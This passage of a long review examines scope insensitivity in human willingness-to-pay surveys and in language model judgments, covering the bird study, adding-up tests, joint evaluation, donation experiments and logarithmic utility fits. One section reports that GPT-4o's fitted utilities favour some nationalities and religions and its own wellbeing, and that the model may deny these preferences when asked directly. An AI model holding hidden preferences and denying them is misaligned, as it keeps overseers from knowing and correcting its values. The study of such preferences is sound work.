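Each shopper saw only one number, so nobody in the study said that 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds were worth the same. Because the versions went out at random, the results show that the number made little difference to the average answer, but not how any one person's answer would change with it. Some people might have named very different sums if they had seen both numbers. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, argued in a foreword to the 2010 edition that this design is more demanding than a market, where people can see the alternatives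 before they choose.

### Embedding

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch studied a related problem, which they called embedding, in a 1992 paper. They asked some people what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and others what they would pay for better rescue equipment and personnel, which are only one part of preparedness. The two groups offered about the same amount. But people who had just valued preparedness as a whole gave the equipment and personnel a much lower value than people who considered them alone.

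Economists accept the second result. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) explains that a good should be worth less to people who have already paid for similar goods, because they have less money left and less need for the good. But the effect can be very large. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) cites a survey in which people who considered only the Alaskan coast offered $85 to protect it from oil spills. Other respondents, who first named a sum for environmental programmes in general and then divided it up, gave the coast 29 cents. Even if theory allows both figures, an agency would still have to decide which one to use.

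The first result is harder to reconcile with economics, because people should pay more for a whole than for one of its parts if they want the rest of it. Kahneman and Knetsch's most cited example was that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more tax to preserve fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, Muskoka. Carson calculated from Kahneman's 1986 graph that the payment for all the lakes was about 50% higher, and pointed out that neither publication tested the claim statistically. Whether 50% is small depends on how large the difference should be, which the usual test doesn't determine.

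### What the two tests require

A scope test checks whether people value a larger amount of a good at least as highly as a smaller amount included in it. Researchers can ask separate groups about the two amounts, as in the bird study, or ask the same people about both. The test sets no minimum for the difference, so people who offered one dollar more for a hundred times as many birds would pass if the sample was large enough to detect that difference.

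The adding-up test, which the economist Peter Diamond and his co-authors proposed in 1993, does constrain the size of the difference. Suppose A and B are two polluted lakes. Write W(A) for what a person would pay to clean lake A, and W(B | A) for what the same person would then pay to clean lake B, having already paid for A. The payment for cleaning both at once should be

W(A and B) = W(A) + W(B | A).

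W(A and B) equals W(A) plus W(B | A) by the definition of willingness to pay. Paying W(A) for lake A and then W(B | A) for lake B leaves the person as well off as at the start, and so does paying W(A and B) for both lakes at once. The equality is exact only if the person answers the question about B after W(A) has been deducted from their income, but for payments of a few dozen dollars the deduction makes little difference.

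Suppose people offer $30 to clean lake A, $36 to clean both lakes A and B, and $25 to clean lake B if A is already clean. They pass the scope test, because $36 is more than $30. They fail the adding-up test, because the separate offers for A and B total $55, more than the $36 offered for both. If they had offered $6 for lake B instead of $25, they would have passed both tests. So people can value the second lake much less than the first and still pass both tests, as long as they give that lower value when asked about it directly.

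Diamond and his co-authors asked people how much they would pay to protect wilderness areas from logging. People offered little or nothing more for three areas than for one. Yet people who were told that one or two areas were already protected offered as much for the next one as others had offered for the first.

Carson accepts the logic of the test but thinks it is hard to run, because respondents must imagine having already received and paid for one good. He adds that people also fail it with ordinary purchases. In a 1997 experiment by Ian Bateman and colleagues, students failed it with coffee and pizza. This is a fair defence of surveys against the charge that they are worse than markets, but it is less help to someone who needs to know what the bundle is worth, because the answer still depends on whether people are asked to value it whole or in parts.

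### A feeling about a typical case

Kahneman and colleagues think that respondents in these surveys are expressing attitudes in dollars, not reporting economic preferences. They use "attitude" to mean a tendency to like or dislike something, more or less intensely. The story about the ponds probably brings to mind an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in black oil, and people's feelings about that image largely determine what they offer. The image is the same however many birds die, so the number has little effect unless something draws attention to it.

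This account has the advantage of also covering judgments unrelated to money. After an unpleasant experience, such as holding a hand in cold water, people tend to judge the whole episode by how bad a typical moment was and largely ignore how long it lasted. The account also fits a study in which Kahneman and Ilana Ritov asked 1,441 museum visitors about 37 public problems. Each visitor used one of four scales: a payment, a degree of political support, a rating of importance, or the satisfaction they would expect from contributing. The problems came out in much the same order on all four scales. The rank correlations between payments and the other measures ran from 0.76 to 0.84, nearly as high as the reliability of the payments (0.87). *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* describes the same pattern for 16 threats to health or the environment.

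These correlations are weak evidence, because people with ordinary economic preferences would also pay more to solve problems they considered important. A better test comes from an unpublished study in which Kahneman and Ritov described declines in animal populations and asked how much of a $40 contribution people would divert to restoring them. They varied both the species and the size of the decline. A larger decline raised the contribution by about the same number of dollars for every species. But if people cared three times as much about each dolphin as about each member of some obscure species, a further loss of a given size should matter three times as much for dolphins. People seem to have added the size of the loss to the importance of the species, when they should have multiplied the two.

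Kahneman and colleagues call inadequate sensitivity to amount "inevitable" in surveys like the bird study. They still expect amount to have some effect when the number is conspicuous and easy to interpret, but not a large enough effect to satisfy the adding-up test.

### Paying for moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch had earlier suggested that people are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. If saving 2,000 birds is about as satisfying as saving 200,000, people will pay about the same for either. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* provides some evidence that moral motives affect the answers. A psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the question presented the payment as a tax. Moral satisfaction is therefore a more natural explanation for pledges to charity than for the bird study,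 where everyone would have paid through higher prices.

Carson replies that economists don't care about motives as long as people would really pay. That may be enough for a cost-benefit analysis. But moral satisfaction benefits the person who pays, not the birds, so a payment for it is weak evidence of how much better the world is with more birds in it.

The main problem for this explanation is that people also respond weakly to amount when no good cause is involved. Morrison (2000), in *Embedding and Substitution in Willingness to Pay*, analysed a British survey in which 414 people said what they would pay for a safety feature in their own car. It would reduce only their own risk of injury and do nothing for their passengers. For one serious injury, the survey asked about a risk reduction of 4 in 100,000 and another of 12 in 100,000. On average, people offered only 20% more for the larger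 one, and many offered the same sum for both. (Kahneman and colleagues give the increase in this survey as 29%.)

Morrison explains the weak response by dividing each payment into a generic part, which is the same for all goods that can substitute for one another, and a specific part for the particular good. For example, a driver might offer £50 for any improvement in road safety, and only a few pounds more for a larger reduction in risk. She removed the embedding effect from the survey by separating these parts, and concluded that most of the seemingly inconsistent answers conform to economic theory. But the model doesn't explain why the generic part is so large.

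Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments to compare explanations for this weak response in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*. The results generally didn't fit the idea that people get a warm glow from taking part, or that they treat the question as a request for a contribution. Baron and Greene favoured an explanation based on prominence, in which people concentrate on whatever seems most important about a good, such as its type, and give too little weight to its quantity.

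### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

The psychologist Christopher Hsee distinguished separate evaluation, in which people judge one option by itself, from joint evaluation, in which they judge several side by side. Some attributes are harder to judge in isolation than others. Anyone can tell that a bird soaked in oil is in bad condition, but few people know whether 20,000 is a large number of waterfowl to lose in a year. Seeing 20,000 next to 200,000 gives them a comparison. Kahneman and colleagues use this idea to explain why the number of birds had so little effect when each group saw only one number.

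They also found that a comparison can change which of two problems seems more important. Museum visitors rated the importance of the damage that cyanide fishing does to coral reefs and of an increase in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. The reefs averaged 3.78 and the cancer 3.24 when visitors saw the problem in question first, but 3.62 and 4.26 when they had already seen the other one. People who see one problem probably compare it with others of the same kind. The reefs seem serious for an ecological problem, and the cancer seems fairly minor for a public health problem. People generally give health a higher priority, but this becomes apparent only when they compare the two problems directly.

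If Hsee is right, people should respond more to amount when they see several amounts, and in many experiments they do. When the length of an unpleasant episode varies from trial to trial, for instance, people take some account of it. But the drivers in Morrison's analysis valued both risk reductions in the same interview and still responded weakly, so seeing both amounts isn't always enough. A stronger response also isn't necessarily more accurate, because when two descriptions differ only in a number, respondents may guess that the number is supposed to matter and adjust their answers.

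### Diminishing value and limited budgets

Economists can explain the weak response without assuming that people are making a mistake. The marginal value of a good, meaning the value of one more unit, usually falls as people get more of it. Carson complains that critics sometimes unreasonably expect payments to rise almost in proportion to the amount. If payments rose in proportion, a household that offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 a year for 200,000, which few of the shoppers could have afforded.

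A limited budget rules out a proportional response, but it doesn't explain an increase of only $8. Kahneman and colleagues consider the sums in these surveys too small for income to matter much. Respondents might still set aside a fixed amount for environmental causes, whatever their income, but Baron and Greene found little support for such separate budgets.

Diminishing value could explain the bird results only if the value of each extra bird fell extremely steeply. At $80 for 2,000 birds, each bird is worth 4 cents. The other 198,000 birds add $8, or about a thousandth as much per bird. Carson suggests that the questionnaire might justify such a drop, because it gave the deaths both as numbers and as shares of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". He thinks many professional ecologists would have responded the same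 way as the shoppers. He reports that Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a mall with losses of 1% and 10% of the population, and found a sizeable difference in what people would pay.

Hanemann's result suggests that people do respond to a tenfold difference when they can interpret it, but it doesn't fully explain the original answers. Two thousand birds are about 0.02% of the population. If people had cared only about the population's survival, their answers would have hardly varied with the number of birds, but they would also have offered almost nothing to save two thousand, not $80.

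The adding-up test checks for diminishing value by measuring what the next unit is worth to people once they have the first. In the wilderness study, the second and third areas were worth as much to people as the first, so diminishing value can't explain why they offered so little extra for all three. Kahneman and colleagues also raise the practical worry that if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes really satisfied the public's demand for clean lakes, polluters could safely ignore the rest.

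### Poor surveys and better ones

Defenders of contingent valuation have always admitted that a bad survey can produce a weak response to amount. Carson lists several causes. Respondents may take one lake as a symbol of all lakes, think in different units from the researcher, or doubt that the government will deliver what the survey promises. They may also see that two supposedly different goods are the same. For example, a survey might tell one group that buying a habitat will protect two endangered species, and tell another group that it will protect five. If all five live there, people in the first group may reasonably conclude that they would be paying to protect all five.

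The bird study has a similar weakness, since all three versions describe the same nets over the same ponds. In focus groups, Desvousges and colleagues found that many people were estimating a programme's cost rather than its worth to them, so they added a sentence to the questionnaire to discourage this. Any shoppers who still estimated the cost would have had no reason to name a higher sum for more birds, because the nets cost the same however many birds they save. The researchers did prepare the survey with care, trying out drafts on 199 people, which they said was more testing than earlier studies had done.

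Carson's main evidence is that people respond more to amount in better surveys. His 1997 review identified 30 comparisons between separate groups in which people offered significantly more for the larger good. He gives particular weight to two large surveys conducted in person, one about deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone at Kakadu in Australia. In both, people offered nearly twice as much for the larger good, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. He concludes that the method does not inevitably produce scope insensitivity.

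This evidence refutes the claim that people always ignore amount, but we can't tell from a count of successes how often careful surveys fail. Kahneman and colleagues also dispute what the Los Angeles survey measured. The smaller programme would have helped two obscure species of fish, while the larger one would also have helped bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People may have paid more because they care more about eagles than about white croakers. If so, they might have offered almost as much for the eagles alone as for all four species.

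### How much response is enough

Researchers usually run a scope test by checking whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, so the result depends partly on the number of respondents. If each group in the bird study had contained 10,000 people, with the same averages and spread of answers, the $8 difference would have been highly significant. The study would have passed the test, even though the average payment was only 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds.

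The surveys varied the amount by different factors, so the last column of the table compares them by how much each doubling of the amount adds to the payment. This assumes that payment W depends on amount Q as W ∝ Q^b. If b is 1, payment doubles whenever the amount doubles, and if b is 0, the amount has no effect. The wilderness and drinking-water results come from other researchers cited by Kahneman and colleagues, and the road-injury result is Morrison's.

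| Good | Change in amount | Change in average payment | Increase per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfowl saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% more | 1.4% |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 times | 28% more | 4% |
| Own risk of a serious road injury reduced | 3 times | 20% more | 12% |
| Risk from chlorinated drinking water reduced | about 600 times | 4 times as much | 16% |

In the drinking-water survey, the payment rose from $3.78 to $15.23 as the risk rose 600-fold. The two sides can read this result very differently. The payment clearly responded to the amount, but Kahneman and colleagues consider the response far too small for standard economics to explain.

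Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, criticized scope tests in general because the usual test doesn't address whether the response is as large as it should be. Judging that requires knowing what people would pay for the additional amount once they have the smaller one, and few surveys include that question. They reviewed the studies that had run a scope test and found that only three provided the necessary information, so in the vast majority it was impossible to tell whether the response was large enough.

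They also argued that a 2009 survey by David Chapman and colleagues had found a response that was significant but too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, answered that this criticism was invalid because it misinterpreted the survey. Their reply defends only that study and doesn't remove the general problem. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, accepts that the problem is real and says that a plausible response has to be economically as well as statistically significant. The NOAA panel had also demanded an adequate response, but it never said how large that response should be.

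### When a weak response is an error

For some goods, theory predicts how large the response should be. Suppose a serious injury would lower a driver's utility by L, and an extra pound would raise it by m. Reducing the probability of the injury by r raises expected utility by rL, so the driver should pay up to about rL/m for it. Tripling r should roughly triple the payment, as long as the payment is small compared with the driver's income. An increase of only 20% therefore looks like an error. Part of the error may come from the survey, which recorded every answer above £500 as £501, so people who reached this limit for the smaller reduction couldn't offer more for the larger one. Carson adds that people often misunderstand small risks, both in surveys and when buying insurance.

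The birds have no such benchmark, because the right response depends on what a person cares about. For someone who minds the suffering of each bird, 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 2,000. Someone else may object to leaving open pools of oil where animals can drown, and may want the nets however many birds they would save. More of a good can even be worse, as in Carson's example of people who would welcome a few more wolves but not a great many. Respondents with any of many such attitudes could offer $80, so we can't tell from the payment which attitude a respondent holds.

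The amount people would pay also depends on their own circumstances. Someone might believe that curing 200,000 people of an illness is a hundred times as good as curing 2,000, yet give $50 in either case because that is all they can spare. This is not irrational, but the donor's belief is a better guide than the payment to how good the two outcomes are. Diminishing marginal value may also justify a shopper offering less for each additional item without justifying a similar pattern in a value function. The 200,000th patient benefits from the cure as much as the first, even if the donor cares less about each additional patient.

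Inconsistent answers, such as those about the wilderness areas, can't all be correct, but consistent answers could also be wrong, because people could be consistently indifferent to a number they had never understood. To find out whether a weak response to amount reflects what people value, researchers would have to show them the amounts together, make sure they understood, explain what their answers implied, and see whether they changed those answers.

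## How model judgments respond to amount

Depending on how the question is asked, a language model's judgments can change very little with the size of an outcome or almost in proportion to it. Researchers have varied the amount of money won or lost, the number of people in need and the number of people saved. Amount should affect the answer differently in each case, so a judgment that doesn't change with the amount is not always wrong.

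### How a gain or loss would feel

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how winning or losing money would feel. In the main task, they prompted each model to imagine a gamble with a 50% chance of a stated win or loss and to rate that outcome from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The sums ranged from £0.20 to £12. They ran at least 30 independent series of queries per model and treated each series as a simulated participant. Each outcome appeared in its own prompt, so the model had no other sum to compare it with.

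They summarized the ratings with a power function, fitted separately to gains and losses. For a gain of x pounds the rating is

v(x) = β·x^ρ,

and for a loss it has the same form with a minus sign. Here β is the size of the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ determines how the rating grows. If ρ is 1, doubling the sum doubles the rating. If ρ is 0.2, doubling the sum raises the rating by only 15%, and if ρ is near 0 the sum makes almost no difference.

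The exponents for the nine models trained to follow instructions ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini, the most extreme, rated a £1 win at about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room for a bigger win to score higher. But the limits of the scale explain only part of the pattern. Llama 4 Maverick's fitted ratings were −8 for a £1 loss and about −20 for a £12 loss, both far from the limit.

The researchers then gave two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, something to compare each sum with. One version of the prompt included the model's own earlier ratings. In another, the model rated all 40 wins and losses in a single list. In a separate task, both models rated how it would feel to own a stock that had risen or fallen by a stated percentage. The table gives the range of exponents across the two models, for gains and losses together, and what each exponent implies when the amount doubles.

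| Task | What the model could see | Exponent ρ | Increase in rating per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | One outcome | 0.16 to 0.20 | 12 to 15% |
| Gambles | One outcome and its earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 27 to 47% |
| Gambles | All outcomes | 0.87 to 0.98 | 83 to 97% |
| Stocks | One outcome | 0.26 to 0.43 | 20 to 35% |
| Stocks | One outcome and its earlier ratings | 0.52 to 0.68 | 43 to 60% |
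| Stocks | All outcomes | 0.98 to 0.99 | 97 to 99% |

Hsee's work on separate and joint evaluation would predict this pattern. A prompt that contains only "£12" doesn't indicate whether the next sum will be £5 or £5 million, so the model has no basis for choosing how much of the scale to use. When the prompt contains the whole list, the model can spread its ratings to match. Kimi K2.5's fitted ratings for winning £1 and £12 were about 18 and 30 when it rated wins one at a time, and about 5 and 50 when it rated them together.

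The near-proportional ratings need some caution because rating everything at once also changes the format. The model has to return a bare list of numbers, which alone might encourage it to spread them out. The version with earlier ratings kept the original format and still produced higher exponents, so comparison probably explains at least part of the change. When GPT-5 nano saw the full list, it sometimes repeated the sum as its rating, giving £8 an 8, which would produce an exponent of exactly 1 without any judgment of value. Removing those answers did not change the study's main conclusions. Nobody ran the comparison conditions on the other models.

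### Stronger ratings for gains

In eight of the nine models, a £1 win moved the rating further from zero than a £1 loss did. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. People's ratings in this task respond about equally to gains and losses, but when people choose between gambles, they usually give losses about twice the weight of gains.

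Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may have picked up the asymmetry from human language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. Training a model to be agreeable could also produce it, but the asymmetry also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 405B trained only to predict text. This result is preliminary because it comes from an earlier version of the prompts. In most of the conditions that allowed comparison, the extra weight on gains disappeared, and in one of them Kimi K2.5 gave more weight to losses.

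An optimizer that relied on the separate ratings would make some very bad bets. On the fitted curves for Gemini 3 Flash, winning £1 scores about 38 and losing £10 scores about −30. A coin toss between the two has an expected score of about +4, so the optimizer would accept it even though it loses £4.50 on average. With Kimi K2.5's separate ratings, the optimizer would be too cautious. It would choose a certain £2 (score 21) over an even chance of £12 or nothing (expected score 15). With the joint ratings, it would choose the gamble.

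When Marks and Vollberg had nine models choose between a gamble and a sure sum, five of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. The other four followed expected value less closely, and one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, rarely gambled in either case. A choice presents at least two outcomes together, so these results fit the idea that comparison makes a model more sensitive to amount. They also mean that a model's ratings of single outcomes can be a poor guide to its choices.

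The curved ratings may still be correct answers to the question the researchers asked, which was how an outcome would feel. Winning £12 doesn't feel sixty times as good as winning 20p, and a judge model whose ratings implied that it did would be wrong about people. But £12 buys sixty times as much as 20p, so if the question is how much good the money could do, ratings close to proportional are more accurate. Someone who wants a value function has to ask how much good an outcome does, and can't assume that the exponents for feelings apply there too.

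### Named victims and large groups

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested whether models share the human tendency to give more to one identified person than to a large group described with statistics. The ten experiments covered 16 models and 51,955 trials. In the first, a model had $5 and could give any whole-dollar amount to Save the Children. One version of the appeal described a named child, such as Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other described food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries.

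The models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 to the group, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (d = 0.22). Raiyan compares this with an effect of about 0.10 from a review of human studies, although a later replication with people found no effect. His comparison isn't very secure, because the models' effect was also 0.10 at the more random of his two settings for generating replies, which supplied about three quarters of the trials.

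Individual models ranged from 1.56 for Kimi K2.5 to −0.85 for GPT-5.2, which gave more to the group. Some of these results also depended on the randomness setting. GPT-5.2 favoured the named child (0.44) at the less random setting and the group (−1.57) at the more random one.

The two appeals differ in more than the child's name. The first promises that the money will go to Rokia and improve her life, while the second lists shortages without explaining what a gift would achieve. A model that gave more to Rokia might have been responding to that promise.

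One of Raiyan's main conclusions is that training a model to be a helpful assistant strengthens the effect. His evidence includes two versions of Llama 3 70B. The effect size (d) was 0.47 in the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and 1.38 in the version trained to follow instructions. But the trained model's preference for the named child was only slightly larger in dollars. The base model gave an average of $3.11 to the named child and $2.25 to the group, a difference of 86 cents. The trained version gave $5.00 and $4.01, a difference of 99 cents. Most of the increase in d came from the trained model's gifts varying less, partly because it always gave the named child the full $5.

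### Teaching, comparison and reasoning

Raiyan next told the models about research showing that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Gifts to the named child didn't change, but gifts to the group fell by 18 cents, so the gap grew. In an earlier study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, similar information made people give less to the individual but no more to the group. Nearly 95% of the models could describe the effect correctly when asked, so their failure was not due to ignorance.

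When models saw only one appeal, they gave an average of $2.94 to the named child, Rokia, or $2.78 to the group. Raiyan also showed them both causes at once and had them divide $5 between the two causes and themselves. They gave Rokia $2.47, gave the general fund $1.28 and kept the rest. Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation weakens the effect, because the average gift in this condition fell between the other two. The division suggests the opposite, since the models saw both options and still gave Rokia almost twice as much as the fund, rather than giving priority to the larger number of people.

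This result differs from the one for money, probably because the options are harder to compare. Two sums of money differ only in size, so a model given both can easily relate them. Rokia and the food crisis differ in vividness, in what the gift would achieve and in the number of people affected, and presenting them side by side doesn't show which of these differences should affect the judgment.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared separate ratings with direct comparisons in a hiring task. Five models read pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist, and either rated each letter separately or stated a preference between the two. The average preference differed significantly between the two methods on three of six cultural dimensions. Direct comparisons tended to produce more extreme preferences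 than separate ratings, where the differences were closer to zero. So comparison can make a model's judgments more extreme even when the options contain no numbers, but this result doesn't show that those judgments are better.

In another experiment, Raiyan added instructions to reason before answering. The table gives the average gifts for each prompt.

| Instruction | Named child | Group | Effect (d) |
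|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the gift's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan suggests that in ordinary step-by-step reasoning each sentence builds on the sympathy in the one before, but he hasn't analysed the reasoning to check. A simpler possibility is that the models followed the standard instruction, which told them to consider how many people could be helped and how to use the money most effectively, and noticed that only the appeal for Rokia promised a definite benefit. The last instruction removed the gap mainly by raising gifts to the group, from $2.83 to $3.23. Because it nearly told the models which answer to give, it is better evidence that a prompt can change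 the result than that the models had been making a mistake.

### More people in need, or more people helped

The experiment that looks most like a scope test varied the number of children facing hunger, from one to three million. The average gift fell from $3.29 to $2.38. Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, the tendency for each life to seem less important as the number at risk grows. He argues that a rational giver's response would be linear, or would at least rise with the number of victims.

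That standard is wrong for this task, because the model could never give more than $5. A $5 gift buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are. If it helps one child for a week in either case, a giver who cares only about how much good it does should give the same amount each time. A flat response would therefore be correct, and even the fall might be reasonable if the model treated the single child's case as one that $5 could solve. At least one version of the prompt also gave the single child a name, Amara, and an age, so part of the fall could come from losing those details. The number of victims explained only about 6% of the variation in gifts.

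The same problem affects a comparison of appeals for one sick child and for eight. When the appeal described every child in detail, the average gift was $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for eight. Raiyan describes this as perfect quantity neglect, but eight children need more treatment than one, and a few dollars would buy the same amount of it in either case. Equal gifts would show neglect if the same gift cured one child in one version and all eight in the other.

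A sound test has to vary the number helped and keep everything else the same, as the bird study did with human respondents. An equivalent test for a judge model would have it judge a programme that cures 10, 1,000 or 100,000 people of the same disease for the same price.

A choice between two options tests whether a model responds to number only if a large enough number could change its choice. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) had models choose between saving one human and saving several dogs or pigs. They nearly always saved the human, more consistently than adults or children do. The experiment varied the number saved, but a model that always saves the human could be ignoring the number of animals, or it could rank one human above all of them. A choice between saving ten dogs and saving a hundred would distinguish the two.

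### The logarithmic curve

Mazeika and colleagues did vary the number of people or units that benefit. Each outcome was an amount N of some good X, such as the lives of people from a particular country or years of healthy life for a particular person. They placed these outcomes on a utility scale with the same forced choices and Thurstone model they used for their list of 500 outcomes. For each good they then fitted the curve

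U(N) = a·ln N + b,

where a measures how strongly utility responds to the amount and b is the utility of a single unit. The curve often fitted very closely. The researchers left out goods for which it fitted badly, so their published results cover only the cases where it worked.

Taken literally, the curve describes a very weak response to large numbers. Every doubling adds the same amount, a·ln 2, so going from one life saved to two is worth as much as going from one million to two million. An optimizer maximizing expected utility on this scale would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving a million people or one, because ln 1,000 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 1,000,000.

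But the curve doesn't have to mean that the model puts a lower value on each additional life. Because the unit of a Thurstone scale is noise, some kinds of noise can turn proportional values into a logarithmic curve. Suppose a model values N lives at exactly N, but on each occasion misjudges the value by a random percentage. If the logarithm of its error has standard deviation s, the probability that it chooses N lives over M is

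P = Φ( (ln N − ln M) / (s√2) ),

where Φ is the bell-curve function introduced earlier. This is the Thurstone formula with a mean utility of ln N for N lives. The fitted curve would be perfectly logarithmic, although the model values every life equally. It would simply find 1,000,000 and 1,000,010 lives harder to tell apart than 10 and 20. Choices between gambles with different numbers of lives could separate the two explanations, since a model with proportional values would accept the gamble above.

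### Exchange rates between lives

The researchers used the curves to calculate exchange rates, which state how many units of one good are worth as much as a given amount of another. If Nᵢ units of good i and Nⱼ units of good j have the same utility, then

aᵢ ln Nᵢ + bᵢ = aⱼ ln Nⱼ + bⱼ.

When the two curves have the same slope a, this simplifies to

Nⱼ / Nᵢ = e^((bᵢ − bⱼ)/a).

When the slopes differ, the rate depends on the amounts, so no single number describes the trade-off.

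Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

The formula shows why these rates can be so large. Suppose one life from country i scores 0.46 higher than one from country j. If the slope is 0.2, the exponent is 2.3 and the exchange rate is about 10. If the slope is 1, the same gap gives a rate of about 1.6. A weak response to the number of lives therefore magnifies any difference between groups, because it takes many more lives to offset a small gap in utility. A rate of 10 could come from a strong preference between the countries or from a weak response to the number of lives.

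The random-percentage explanation doesn't remove these exchange rates. It changes what distances on the scale mean, but two outcomes that the model chooses equally often still have the same utility. The more serious doubt is whether the model would choose them equally often.

### Forced choices and ties

These forced choices had no option for rating two outcomes as equally good. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on a scale that included "No preference", and it chose that option for every pair. When they removed the neutral option and left four degrees of preference, its answers produced a ranking of the countries. They didn't calculate exchange rates, so they didn't fully repeat the original experiment. GPT-4o might also have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer about nationality, even if it would favor some countries in a real choice.

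Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choices can still reveal indifference. If a model always picks the same letter when it has no clear preference, averaging over both orders of the options gives a 50–50 result. Across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged data also predicted new choices better. Averaging works for ties that a model breaks by position, but not for ties it breaks by content, for instance by choosing the poorer country, because it will choose the same country in both orders.

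A small tie-breaker like this can produce a large exchange rate. A model might always save the larger number of people and consider nationality only when the numbers are equal. If a researcher asks it about saving 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in each of 11 countries, it will rank the 11 one-life outcomes lowest, ordered by country, then the 11 ten-life outcomes, and so on. If the fitted utilities are evenly spaced, utility rises by 11 steps for each tenfold increase in lives, and the favourite country is 10 steps above the least favoured for the same number of lives. The fit then implies that one life in the favourite country is worth 10^(10/11), or about 8, lives in the least favoured, even though the model would always save two people from the least favoured country over one from the favourite.

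The effect of tie-breaking depends on how far apart the amounts are. If each amount were double the last, the same model would show a rate of less than 2, so tie-breaking could not explain a rate of 10. The simplest check is to ask directly about the trade the curve implies. If GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should usually choose one Japanese person over two Americans.

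A close fit doesn't show that a model's preferences are strong. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities were most accurate for religions, at 99%, but a model that consistently used a trivial tie-breaker would be just as predictable as one with a strong preference.

### When the response is weak or nearly proportional

The clearest evidence of a weak response to amount comes from models that rate one outcome at a time on a scale with fixed ends. For gains of money, the typical exponent was about 0.16, which means the rating rose about 12% each time the amount doubled, similar to the responses in some of the human surveys. Ratings became nearly proportional to the amount when a model rated many amounts of the same thing together. Most of the tested models also followed expected value closely when they chose between gambles. These results concern small sums of money, and the joint ratings come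 from only two models.

The evidence doesn't yet show which kind of response to expect for lives. The donation experiments varied how many people needed help, not how many a gift would help, and the logarithmic curve fits either diminishing or constant value per life. The missing experiment would have a model judge how good it is to cure different numbers of people, first considering one number at a time and then comparing them side by side.

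Joint evaluation would also make it harder to construct a single value function. Kimi K2.5 probably gave £12 a rating near 50 because it was the largest sum on the list. If the list had gone up to £1,000, £12 would probably have scored much lower. A model that rates outcomes in groups can be sensitive to amount within each group, but its scores can't be compared between groups unless the groups share some reference outcomes.

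## How wording and question format change the answer

A valuation should usually change with the amount of good at stake, but it should not change because the question mentioned a price, listed the options in another order or left out a "no preference" box. Both people's and models' answers change for such reasons, so they may not reflect a value at all.

### Suggested prices

A number mentioned just before the question can strongly affect how much people say they would pay, an effect called anchoring. Green, Jacowitz, Kahneman and McFadden (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum what they would give each year to save 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills. Visitors who were given no number first offered $64 on average. Others first said whether they would pay a stated amount and then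 named their own. Their average offer was $20 when the stated amount was $5, and $143 when it was $400. The stated amount contained no information about the birds, but some visitors may have taken it as a hint about what the programme cost or what other people gave.

Anchoring is a problem for the referendum format that the NOAA panel recommended, because a referendum always states a price. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* (Poe, 2016) describes a survey about water flows in the Grand Canyon. The estimated willingness to pay was $91 when people voted yes or no at a stated price, $46 when they picked from a printed list of amounts, and $32 when they named their own amount.

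### Buying, selling and ordering

One of Hausman's complaints was the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. In one of the first surveys to ask about both, American duck hunters said they would want an average of $1,044 to give up a season's hunting, but would have paid only $247 more to keep it.

Part of such a gap may be reasonable, because income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. The two figures can therefore differ greatly for something irreplaceable. But income limits can't explain the gap for cheap goods. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch and John Sinden, half the participants could pay $2 to keep a lottery ticket, and the other half had a free ticket they could sell for $2. Half of the first group paid. If a ticket was worth the same to both groups, about half of the second group should have sold, but 76% refused.

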